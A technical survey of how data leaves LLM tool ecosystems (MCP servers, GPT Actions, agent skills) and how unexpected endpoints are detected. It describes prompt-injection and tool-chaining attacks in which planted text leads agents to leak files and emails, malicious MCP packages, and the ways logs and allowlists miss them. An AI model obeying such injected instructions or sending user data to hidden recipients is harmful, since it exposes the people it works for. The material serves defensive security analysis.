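# Data flows across trust boundaries in LLM tool ecosystems and the detection of unexpected external endpoints

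## Tools, endpoints and trust boundaries

A large language model only produces text, so it depends on tools to look up a forecast, read a file or send an email. These tools are programs or web services that another program calls on the model's behalf. Each use of a tool moves data out of the conversation, and the tool can then pass that data to organisations the user never chose. For example, one release of postmark-mcp, an email tool, began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Detecting such destinations means finding out which network addresses a tool can contact, who controls them, and whether anything about the tool explains why it would contact them.

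Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the catalogue MCP.so for a count of over 16,000 publicly available servers by August 2025. That figure is probably too high. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six catalogues for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found that only 7,223 of 16,646 server records at MCP.so passed their checks. Much of the rest were placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. They counted 8,060 valid servers across all six catalogues.

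### How a model uses a tool

The host application, such as a chat client or a coding assistant, runs the model and calls tools for it. It uses a separate client component to connect to each MCP server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, illustrates the exchange with a weather example. The host application first requests a list of tools. The server returns an entry with a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description in plain English, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The schema has one required argument, `location`, for a city name or zip code. The host application adds the entry to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its reply. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model writes the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the host application sends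 both to the server. The server returns a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. This text also enters the context, and the model uses it to answer the user.

The model can start a tool call without a command from the user. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host application show the user the arguments before sending them. An application can comply with the protocol without following either recommendation.

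A tool's entry may also include a title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. None of these fields is meant to list the network addresses the tool will contact. In the weather example, the only web address is the icon's, and neither the user nor the model learns where the forecast comes from. The publisher writes the description, and no step in the exchange checks it against the code.

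Before the July 2026 revision, the host application and a server had to open a session before the first call. Now each call over the web is a self-contained request whose headers give the type of operation and the tool's name (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company's network gateway can therefore identify which tool its staff are using without reading the body of the request, but the headers don't show where the server sends the data afterwards.

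### Where a tool's code runs

MCP servers can be local or remote. Two other common kinds of tool are GPT Actions and agent skills. A GPT Action lets a custom GPT (a user-configured version of ChatGPT) call a web API, an interface through which programs exchange data. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows using its own permissions.

| Kind of tool | Where its code runs | Whose permissions it uses | Where to look for its destinations |
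|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | On the user's machine | Usually those of the host application | Its code and configuration |
| Remote MCP server | On the operator's machines | The operator's, plus any access the user grants | The host application's configuration, for the first hop only |
| GPT Action | On the API provider's machines | The provider's, plus any access the user grants | The specification file, for the first hop only |
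| Agent skill | Wherever the agent runs | The agent's | Its instructions and scripts |

The Model Context Protocol documentation's example of a typical local server is a filesystem server that the chat client Claude Desktop starts on the user's computer. Its remote example is the server that Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs on its own platform. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local server usually exchanges messages with the host application over standard input and output, the ordinary text channels between programs on one machine. "Local" describes only where the program runs, and a local server can still open a connection to any address that the machine can reach.

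The Model Context Protocol does not limit what a local server can access. According to its *Security Policy*, the local channel "is not a sandbox", and a malicious server can run any code from the moment the user starts it. The protocol's security guidance recommends that host applications add a sandbox that restricts the server's access to files and the network. Zhao and colleagues observe that once a server's command is in the configuration file, most host applications start the server automatically at every launch without asking the user again.

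A host application needs only a URL to connect to a remote server. The user cannot inspect the code running on that server. Guo and colleagues describe how some catalogues host other people's servers, so the company running a server may not have written its code.

The first destination of data is easier to identify with GPT Actions. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* describes how the model turns a request in ordinary language into the structured data an API expects. The developer supplies an OpenAPI specification file, whose `servers` field gives the API's base address, as in OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*. Anyone with the file can therefore see where the data goes first, but not where the API's operator forwards it. Actions are being phased out. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* announces the retirement of custom GPTs in favour of plugins, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for the affected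 Enterprise workspaces.

Agent skills are newer. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes their usual form as a file named SKILL.md, which contains metadata and instructions, plus optional scripts and reference material. An agent loads the metadata first, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts only if it needs them. The paper's example is a code-review skill that directs the agent to read every source file in a folder and run a Python script on each. A skill can send data out even without a script, because its instructions can direct the agent to contact an address using tools it already has.

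### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes to a party or program that someone else controls or that has different obligations or privileges. A question about the weather crosses one when it leaves the host application for a remote server, because another company then holds it under its own terms. If that company buys forecasts from a supplier and forwards the city name, that name crosses a second boundary. A local server is also across a trust boundary, even if it runs with the same privileges as the host application, because someone else wrote it and decides what it does.

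The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed so that the host application keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. But the model has the whole conversation as input when it writes the arguments for a tool call, so it can copy a private detail into any field that accepts text.

Syed (2026) calls the trust between host applications and servers asymmetric in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The host application's developer relies on the server to keep its effects within bounds, while the server's developer relies on the host application to send only vetted arguments. Syed judges that both assumptions often fail. The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs and clients to distrust annotations from unknown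 servers, so the draft goes too far in claiming that the specification defines no normative security requirements. The specification is weaker on enforcement. It requires explicit consent before a host application exposes user data to a server, but acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

### Endpoints, hostnames and registrable domains

An endpoint is a network destination that a tool can contact, identified by a URL, a hostname or an IP address. In the web address `api.example.co.uk/forecast`, the hostname is `api.example.co.uk`, and `/forecast` identifies a resource on that host. The holder of a domain can create any number of hostnames under it, so counting hostnames can overstate how many parties receive data. The registrable domain matters more. It is the part of the hostname that one party registers, in this case `example.co.uk`. Engineers also call it the eTLD+1,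 short for "effective top-level domain plus one label", where a label is one of the pieces between the dots.

A program cannot reliably find the domain an organisation registered by keeping a fixed number of labels from the end of a hostname. Keeping the last two works for `api.example.com`, which gives `example.com`, but reduces `api.example.co.uk` to `co.uk`. Many unrelated businesses have names under `co.uk`, and the program would treat them all as one organisation. Keeping three labels fixes the British case, but then `api.example.com` and `www.example.com` would appear to belong to different organisations.

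No formula can identify the registrable domain in a hostname, because each registry decides at which level people may register names. The Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with submissions from registries, records those decisions. The list defines a public suffix as a name under which internet users can, or once could, register names directly, such as `com` or `co.uk`. To find the registrable domain, software takes the longest entry that matches the end of the hostname and adds one label to the left. For `api.example.co.uk`, the entry is `co.uk` and the registrable domain is `example.co.uk`.

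Browser makers needed the Public Suffix List to stop a website from setting a cookie that every site under `co.uk` would receive. Firewalls now use it to reject rules that are too broad. A rule that permits everything under `github.com` admits one company's machines, whereas the same rule for `github.io` admits pages that any GitHub user can publish. The list changes as registries change their policies, so a program with an old copy will get some of these boundaries wrong.

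### What makes an endpoint unexpected

Suppose the owner of `example.co.uk` publishes a weather tool. When the tool contacts `api.example.co.uk`, it reaches a first-party endpoint, one that the tool's publisher controls. A national weather service would be a third-party endpoint, one that someone else controls, but the tool's purpose explains the connection. If the tool also contacts an advertising company, neither its purpose nor its publisher's identity explains that connection.

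An unexpected endpoint is a destination that the tool's stated purpose, publisher, earlier versions or similar tools give no reason to expect. The tool's description and documentation state its purpose. Earlier versions matter because a tool can change after the user has approved it, a tactic that HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists as a "rug pull". Zhao and colleagues note that some configurations make such changes easy because they fetch the latest release at every launch. Tools with similar functions form a peer group, against which each member can be compared.

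These references can disagree. A tool's description may omit an error-reporting service that most tools in its peer group use, while a new feature may add a domain that no earlier version used but that the description fully explains. A finding is therefore of little use unless it specifies which reference the endpoint doesn't match.

An unexpected endpoint is not necessarily malicious, since publishers change cloud providers, add crash reports and forget to update their documentation. Even a close reading of the code often does not reveal intent. Liu and colleagues state that their scanner for skills cannot reliably distinguish deliberate malice from negligent code or from patterns that are merely dangerous. A publisher can also collect far more data than the task requires without producing an unexpected endpoint, by storing it all at a first-party one.

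### Who can cause the trouble

Zhao and colleagues' threat model assumes a dishonest publisher who releases a server on a public platform, follows the protocol and may even use the official development kit. In one of their examples, the attacker names a server `official-paypal-server`, and the language model may mistake it for the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`. Because the publisher writes both the code and its description, a match between the two is only limited evidence that the server is safe.

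Other attackers take over legitimate tools or the domains they use. The routes Liu and colleagues list include stealing a developer's account and hijacking a code repository. In those cases, versions from before the takeover make a good baseline for comparison. A captured domain is harder to notice because the tool's code doesn't change. If a publisher lets a domain registration lapse and a stranger buys the name, the tool's data goes to the new owner.

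An outsider can do harm without changing the tool, by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that a model reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Syed points out that anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments it passes to tools. If a tool fetches any web page the model requests, an attacker can have it fetch an address that contains the user's data, and that address will not appear in the tool's code.

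Careless developers can expose data without intending to. Syed describes servers that accept a URL without checking where it leads, so a hostile prompt can direct them to 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes MCP software that leaves users' credentials in unencrypted files. An ordinary backup program may then copy those files to cloud storage, sending the credentials to an outside company that the MCP software never contacted.

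### Detection methods and how to score them

Static analysis means examining a tool's code, descriptions and configuration without running it. It can cover code that rarely runs, but there is little to examine when a remote server's operator keeps the code private. Runtime observation means running a tool and recording the connections it attempts. This catches addresses that the code assembles as it runs, but only for the functions that the tester exercises. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and the software that applies it refuses connections to all others.

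Liu and colleagues tested their scanner, SkillScan, on skills they had labelled by hand. About 13 of every 100 alerts were false (86.7% precision), and the scanner missed 17 or 18 of every 100 vulnerable skills (82.5% recall).

Precision also depends on how common harmful tools are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful tools and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 tools are harmful, it raises 189 alerts, 90 of them correct, for a precision of 48%. If only ten are harmful, the same detector raises about 109 alerts, nine of them correct, and its precision falls to 8%.

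## The path of user data from a conversation to an outside service

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room, and the assistant uses a travel company's MCP server. That server passes the booking to another firm's reservations API, and that firm uses a payment processor and a fraud-checking service. The user chose the assistant and perhaps the travel company, but the booking details may reach all of these organisations.

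| Where the data is | What is present | Who controls it | Who can see the next hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, uploaded files, stored profile, earlier tool results | The host application's developer and the model's provider | The user, if the host application lists its tools |
| Model-written arguments | Values the model copied or inferred from the conversation | The host application, which can still block the call | The user, if the host application displays the call |
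| Host application | The arguments, the tool's name and any access token | The host application's developer and the user | The user, who can look up the server's URL or launch command |
| MCP server | The arguments, the server's own credentials, and any files a local server reads | The publisher, and for a remote server its operator | The user for a local server, only the operator for a remote one |
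| Upstream API | Whatever the server forwards | The API's provider | The API's provider |
| The API's suppliers | Whatever the API's provider forwards | Each supplier | Each supplier |

### What the model puts into a call

A hotel needs the dates and a guest's name, but the conversation usually holds far more than that. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that models build tool arguments from user profiles, past messages, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. They argue that permission to read this material is not permission to send it to every destination. The profile that supplies the guest's name, for example, may also contain a passport number and a home address.

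*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) measured how often models send such extras. The study tested four models, from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, on 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. It labelled each available value as one to send, withhold or ask the user about. The models succeeded at 96% of the tasks, but they sent about 80% of the values they should have withheld or asked about. Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt cut that rate to 8% or less for every model, but task success fell to between 48% and 87%.

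After the model writes a call, Fu and Fu's software, ArguShield, checks each value before the host application sends the call. It reduced unauthorised disclosure to 9% on ordinary tasks and 6% on high-risk ones. About 97% of tasks still succeeded, assuming the user approved every necessary value when prompted.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three commercial models on 20 tasks. Between 81% and 88% of calls contained at least one unnecessary private item. GPT-4o had the best result with a privacy prompt, but more than a third of its calls still contained such items. Both studies gave the models access to private data, so their rates don't measure how often such data leaks in real conversations.

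Free-text fields, such as one called `notes`, make this kind of disclosure easier. Shayesteh and Wilson (2026), cited by Fu and Fu, found at least one loosely constrained text field in 36.9% of 2,344 GPT Action specifications.

The host application is the last place where the user can reliably read the whole request before someone else's code receives it.

### Local and remote servers

The user can watch a local server's connections with a firewall or a network monitor. Encryption normally hides the content of the traffic, but the monitor still records the addresses. If the travel company's server ran locally, the user would see its connections to the reservations API and to any analytics company.

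With a remote server, the same monitor shows only one connection, to that server. The traffic on the user's machine would look the same whether the operator forwarded the booking to the reservations API alone or also to a logging company and an advertising network.

Remote MCP servers and local packages are both now common. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising in tool results, contacted 332,130 remote MCP endpoints in November 2026, and 101,363 of them listed their tools without asking for credentials. The study also examined the code of 122,656 local packages. Remote servers can disappear quickly, which makes observations hard to repeat. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of internet-facing servers, found that 193 of 464 servers confirmed in one run were unreachable about three days later.

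A local server may do little more than pass requests to a remote service. Pouryousef and colleagues found 52 local packages that put advertisements in their results. In 22 of them, the paid links came from the operator's backend, which runs on the operator's own machines. The researchers had to rely mostly on operators' statements to work out who had added those links. In three others, all published by ForgeMesh, the backend added a sponsored card from the Lulu advertising network. A user watching one of these packages could see it contact the backend, but not what the backend exchanged with Lulu.

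Running a server locally therefore lets the user observe one more hop, the first outside service the server contacts. The user cannot observe the reservations firm's payment processor or fraud checker whether the server is local or remote. A privacy policy may name them, but no measurement on the user's machine can confirm that the policy's list is complete.

### What comes back

The result returns through the same organisations, and each can add to it or change it. A hotel listing can therefore carry a prompt injection into the model's context. For example, an instruction in the listing could cause the assistant to include the guest's passport number in its next request.

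*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, which manages programs running in a computing cluster. One of its tools returns log text, and text planted in a log could influence a later tool call and cause commands to run.

Advertising is a milder case of outside content entering the context, and it is still rare. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 open endpoints, or 0.57%. Their test queries drew 6,499 ads from 226 servers, and only 9.3% of those ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Some tools returned different ads when the researchers changed the topic of the query or added an intention to buy.

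The ad links matter for endpoint analysis because an agent may open them. The destination was not visible in 64.9% of the links, most often because they pointed to a redirect on the operator's own host. A hostname check would classify such a link as first-party even though it redirects to an advertiser. EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses that browsers use to block ads, matched only 4.5% of the ad links.

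### Tracing both directions in a server's code

Hou and colleagues built a static analyser, MCP-BiFlow, to find unsafe flows in both directions. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation. On the request side, the source is the arguments of a tool call, and the sensitive operations include running commands, reading files, querying databases and making network requests. On the return side, the source is outside content such as a web page, and the analyser checks whether that content reaches the result the server sends back.

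One example is a tool that fetches web pages. On the request-side path, the model supplies a `url`, the server checks its format and passes it to a helper function, and the helper requests the page. On the return-side path, the server trims the page's text to a maximum length and returns it.

MCP-BiFlow works in three stages:

1. It finds the function that handles each tool. Ordinary analysers often miss these functions because MCP servers register tools in many ways. MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 patterns for publishing a tool and 16 for routing a call to its code.
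2. It marks the sources and sensitive operations for that tool. A language model helps only where the code leaves unclear whether the caller really controls a value.
3. It traces forwards from the sources and backwards from the sensitive operations and returned results, and keeps the paths that meet. It then discards those that an effective safeguard blocks, such as a strict allowlist or a fixed base address.

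On a benchmark of 32 publicly reported vulnerabilities, MCP-BiFlow found 30, a recall of 93.8%. Of the four existing analysers compared, MCPScan found 11, Snyk Code 10, Semgrep 8 and CodeQL 1. The benchmark contains no safe code, so it cannot measure false alarms. All 32 cases involve the request side and only eight also involve the return side, so the result is weak evidence about leaks that occur only in returned data.

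Hou and colleagues tested the analyser on real servers. They gathered 63,639 distinct repositories from three catalogues and narrowed them to 15,452 that appeared to be working MCP servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The analyser found 549 groups of suspected flaws in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of the confirmed paths, 111 allowed code execution, five allowed unsafe database queries and two let a caller direct the server's network requests.

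In one confirmed case, a text editor inserted a file path into a system command after checking only that the path was absolute, so an attacker could use a crafted path to run other commands. In another, a server that retrieves public security reports executed part of an outside API's reply as code. Anyone who controlled that reply could have attacked the server before the model read anything.

MCP-BiFlow's threat model assumes that whoever wrote the host application and the server meant no harm, and that attackers act only through inputs and outside content. The method therefore does not look for dishonest publishers. If a publisher wrote a fixed address into the code and sent every booking there, the caller would not control the destination, and a fixed destination is one of the method's grounds for rejecting a suspected flaw. In the first round of review, Hou and colleagues rejected 53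 groups because the target was fixed or came only from configuration. Rejecting these cases is reasonable in a search for exploitable bugs, but a search for hidden recipients would have to keep them and establish who owns each address.

### What GPT Actions collected in 2024

GPT Actions give a broader view of the first hop because their specification files list the data they request. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) crawled about 119,000 custom GPTs in May 2024 and found 4,592 distinct Actions. About 5,500 of the GPTs (4.6%) used an Action. Most of the Actions (82.9%) were third-party, meaning their registrable domain differed from the GPT publisher's.

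Developers describe the same information in many ways and several languages, so Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 40,261 field descriptions into 145 data types. Human reviewers checked 2,013 of these labels and judged about 92% correct. Nearly half of the Actions requested at least five types of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. Third-party Actions requested 6.03% more on average than first-party ones.

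| Data requested | Share of GPTs with Actions |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 46.5% |
| URLs | 25.6% |
| User interaction data | 20.4% |
| Email addresses | 6.5% |
| API keys | 6.1% |
| Names | 3.8% |
| Passwords | 0.7% |

Of these GPTs, 9.1% included an Action that asked for passwords, API keys or other credentials, although OpenAI's rules forbade it. The task-management GPT Cax TaskPal, for example, asked for a username and password in plain text. Another GPT asked for chest X-rays and sent them to its developer's API, whose privacy policy the researchers could not open.

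Some recipients were advertising services. A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef contained one Action that found recipes and another from an advertising company, Adzedek. The recipe Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek's received the entire query, including health details. AdIntelli, another advertising Action, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs that used Actions and collected each GPT's name and description along with keywords from the conversation. A service present in many GPTs could link a person's activity across them, though Wu and colleagues did not show that AdIntelli did so.

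All Actions in a GPT shared one context window, so information meant for one Action could end up in a call to another. Most of the GPTs with Actions had only one, but about 9% had between two and ten. More than half of the GPTs with several Actions connected to different domains. Two Actions, from Zapier and JustPaid, could load further Actions while running. Zapier's offered access to thousands, so users could not learn in advance from its specification file which companies would receive data.

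Other unexpected connections looked accidental. The OpenAI Profile Action, which had served as an example in OpenAI's editor, appeared in 1.93% of GPTs with Actions. Wu and colleagues suspect that many developers had left it in.

Users were unlikely to learn any of this from privacy policies. OpenAI required a policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole, and the interface did not show which Actions a GPT contained. Wu and colleagues retrieved policies for 94% of Actions and used a language model to compare them with the data requested. Of the policies that were identical across several Actions, a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty.

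According to the paper's summary, only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. That figure may be too high, because the analysis behind it seems to count vague statements as well as clear ones. Show Me, for example, is on the paper's list of consistent disclosers but made ten vague disclosures and no clear ones. However, nearly half of the Actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they requested. When reviewers checked 113 policies, they found that about 13% of the mismatches reported by the automated comparison were wrong.

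The study measured what data Actions requested, but not what data ChatGPT sent or where the recipients passed it on. Its findings also reflect Actions as they were in May 2024, and OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs.

### Flows that need more than one tool

A private file can leave the user's machine even if no single tool both reads files and sends data out. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes how an agent can read a file with one tool, extract the relevant part and pass it to another tool that sends email. Users often want this. It becomes a problem when the agent sends more than the user intended, or follows instructions in outside text to send something the user never mentioned.

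In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined how common the necessary abilities are. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, had a language model classify each tool's abilities and checked the results by hand. They then ran the suspicious tools to confirm what those tools could do. They found 487 tools that could bring in outside text, 406 that could read private data and 190 that could send data out, with a few tools having more than one ability. Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one such tool, but only two offered all three abilities.

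The researchers then built ten chains, nine of them from tools on different servers. In each test, a user asked the coding assistant Cursor to fetch a page or message in which the researchers had planted instructions. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent its contents through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that always failed combined web scraping, work plans and a music catalogue, tools with so little in common that the model never used them together.

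A list of domains would not have exposed the Gmail chain, because an email tool is supposed to contact Gmail and the attacker's address appeared only in the message's recipient field. Cursor was also running without asking the user to approve calls, and a confirmation step might have stopped some of the attacks.

Ordinary code analysis misses these chains because the tools don't call each other in their code. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can write a blocked command into a file with the first tool and then have the second tool run the file. The connection exists only in the order of the calls, which the model or the user chooses at run time.

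The analyser SCAN-MCP links tools when one could supply data or create conditions that another would use. It scanned 10,121 servers and flagged 8,422 possible chains, each within a single server. The researchers tested 20 of these in a sandbox and confirmed 19. In all 19, the harmful effect disappeared when they ran the last tool without the earlier steps. The sample is small, and most of the flagged chains remain unconfirmed.

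#### Capability-flow graphs

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, searched for dangerous combinations of agent skills. Their system, KnotScryer, summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect. It then builds a graph in which a link between two skills means that the agent could pass data from one to the other. A link requires four conditions:

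- The output is of a type that the other skill accepts.
- The agent can see the output.
- The agent can supply the other skill's input.
- The skills' instructions or code contain evidence for the claims about visibility and control.

KnotScryer searches the graph for forbidden paths. To find data leaks, it looks for a route from private outputs to a skill that can send data over the network without specific authorisation. It drops a route if a step removes the sensitive content or asks for permission. It then replays each remaining path with a marker in place of the data, and a language model judges whether a plausible task would connect the steps.

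Li and colleagues applied KnotScryer to 13,598 skills that the ClawHub marketplace had reviewed and labelled clean, and found 612 suspect chains, covering data leaks, prompt injection, code execution and the planting of false information. They tested every chain with three agent programs and three models, allowing up to two attempts each time, and the attacks succeeded in 79.2% of the combinations. In 84 of the chains, a Cisco scanner had labelled every skill safe.

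In one demonstration, an agent had a skill for reading Outlook email and another for sending email to any address. The inbox held a finance director's message listing contract amounts and a phishing message that asked the agent to send audit-related emails to an outside address. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". The agent read both messages and sent the contract amounts to the attacker. The phishing message named the sending skill, so the attacker needed to know what the user had installed.

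The four conditions greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. Among 1,062 popular skills, a simpler method that linked skills by risk labels produced 829,462 associations, while KnotScryer produced 13 candidate chains. With the model GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of tests on a sample of the label-based associations and 85.6% of tests on KnotScryer's chains. This comparison somewhat favors KnotScryer because its rate comes from the full collection, while the label-based rate comes from the popular skills alone. The experiments also cannot show how many dangerous chains KnotScryer missed.

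#### How many combinations are really dangerous

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader rule, which flags two skills whenever their combined abilities match one of ten forbidden patterns. The pattern for data leaks needs only one skill that can read files and another that can use the network. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 matched no pattern alone. The rule flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

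Most of those warnings were wrong. The researchers reviewed 20 matches for each pattern, with two language models assisting a human, and estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). For data leaks, the most common pattern, only two of the 20 were real. If the different matches for a pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all pairs would be dangerous.

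Wang and colleagues also found that installing a dangerous pair of skills did not make a model more likely to misuse it. They directly asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only the skills available. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills.

Results varied widely between models and between studies. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine of Wang and colleagues' direct requests to download and run a program. But when Li and colleagues hid instructions in content that a skill retrieved, attacks on the same model succeeded in 75.1% of tests.

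## Security risks of unexpected endpoints

Unexpected endpoints have exposed emails, passwords and login credentials, but the evidence of harm varies widely between kinds of cases. The signs a defender could look for also depend on how the endpoint got there.

| How the endpoint got there | Documented case | What a connection log would show | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update added it | postmark-mcp, 2025 | Only the expected mail provider | Copied emails, number unknown |
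| The tool was a lure | Fake crypto-exchange servers, 2026 | Unfamiliar hosts, starting at launch | About $49,900 paid to attackers |
| A domain lapsed | Six expired server domains, 2026 | The same hostname as before | Exposure only |
| Settings or a login exchange redirected traffic | Claude Code and the MCP Python SDK, 2026 | An unfamiliar host | Mostly researchers' demonstrations |
| Someone steered the tool to an internal address | Servers from Google, JPMorgan and others, 2026 | An internal address, on the server's side | Flaws found by a researcher |

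### A trusted package changes

The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail-delivery service. A developer with the username phanpak uploaded it to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025. According to Koi, a security company that sells monitoring of such packages, 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing messages to an address at giftshop.club.

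Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows how the copies were sent. When the model calls the `sendEmail` tool, the function puts the sender, recipient, subject, body and blind-copy address into one record and passes it to Postmark's own client library, which submits it to Postmark. The endpoints for sending email listed in Postmark's *New MCP Server for AI-Powered Email* are on `api.postmarkapp.com`. Postmark's servers then deliver one copy to the intended recipient and another to giftshop.club. The user's machine never contacts giftshop.club, so a connection log shows only the host this tool is supposed to contact.

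Several common defences would not have stopped or revealed the copies. Snyk advised users to block giftshop.club at the edge of their network, but Postmark's servers sent the copies from outside that network. An allowlist containing only Postmark would have let the messages through. A prompt showing the call's arguments would have looked normal too, because the tool's input schema has no blind-copy field. The tool's response to the model gives the message's ID, visible recipient and subject, but not the extra address.

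The blind copies appear in mail logs, which Koi and Snyk told users to check. The address was also in the code as plain text. Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so anyone comparing them could have seen it. Koi says its software flagged the package when its behaviour changed in 1.0.16. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also marks that version as the first malicious one.

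Estimates of the damage rest on very little data. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports 1,643 total downloads, including those of the clean versions. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi called this a "guestimate" and did not base it on any count of messages that reached giftshop.club. Koi also wrote that the package copied every email, but the package's other sending tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, has no blind-copy line.

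Koi describes the package as a tool that gained its users' trust before it turned malicious, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months. But by Snyk's dates, the malicious version came only about two days after the first, so users probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's name than because of its own record. Postmark said after the discovery that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Koi found that the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and added the blind-copy line. Postmark's genuine package is now named `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`, which includes its parent company's name.

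The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. That stopped new installations, but existing installations kept sending blind copies. Users whose configuration fetched the latest release at every launch, a practice that Zhao and colleagues warn about, could have received version 1.0.16 without doing anything.

A genuine publisher's name doesn't guarantee that software is safe either, because someone may tamper with the marketplace that distributes it. On 29 October 2026, a backdoored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) lists the affected releases as the Windows and macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were clean. The same version from the publisher's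 own site is a useful baseline for checking software like this.

### A server built as a lure

Some tools are malicious from the first release. In November 2026, the application-security company Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub that posed as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders on these exchanges earn points toward token giveaways, and the servers were described as tools for checking a wallet's points and eligibility. On Windows, they installed one program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard.

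Once a user had copied one of the fake MCP servers from GitHub and added it to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline, the malware could run without further action by the user or the model. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Apiiro's test on an isolated machine. When the agent started the server, a hidden task started too. The server installed its dependencies and fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after launch. On a later start, it reached the same point in about seven seconds.

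The agent had not called any tool by then, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. A tester who recorded connections only during tool calls would also have missed the download.

The malware's network traffic was partly hidden among ordinary connections. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the payload came from hosts under failproxy.space or nailproxy.space through Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A log that recorded only IP addresses would have shown Cloudflare. In 29 of the operation's 36 repositories, the code could also fall back to connecting directly to Cloudflare IP addresses with certificate checks turned off. These connections need no hostname lookup, so a log of lookups would not include them. The stealer then sent browser data, crypto wallets and chat-program data to an IP address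 in a different network, with a domain as a backup.

The operation, which Apiiro calls MIOU, attracted users by manipulating GitHub's search results. Apiiro ran 54 searches that a developer might make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from batches of fake accounts. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active. The servers were never in a package registry, so scanners that check registries had nothing to inspect. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November.

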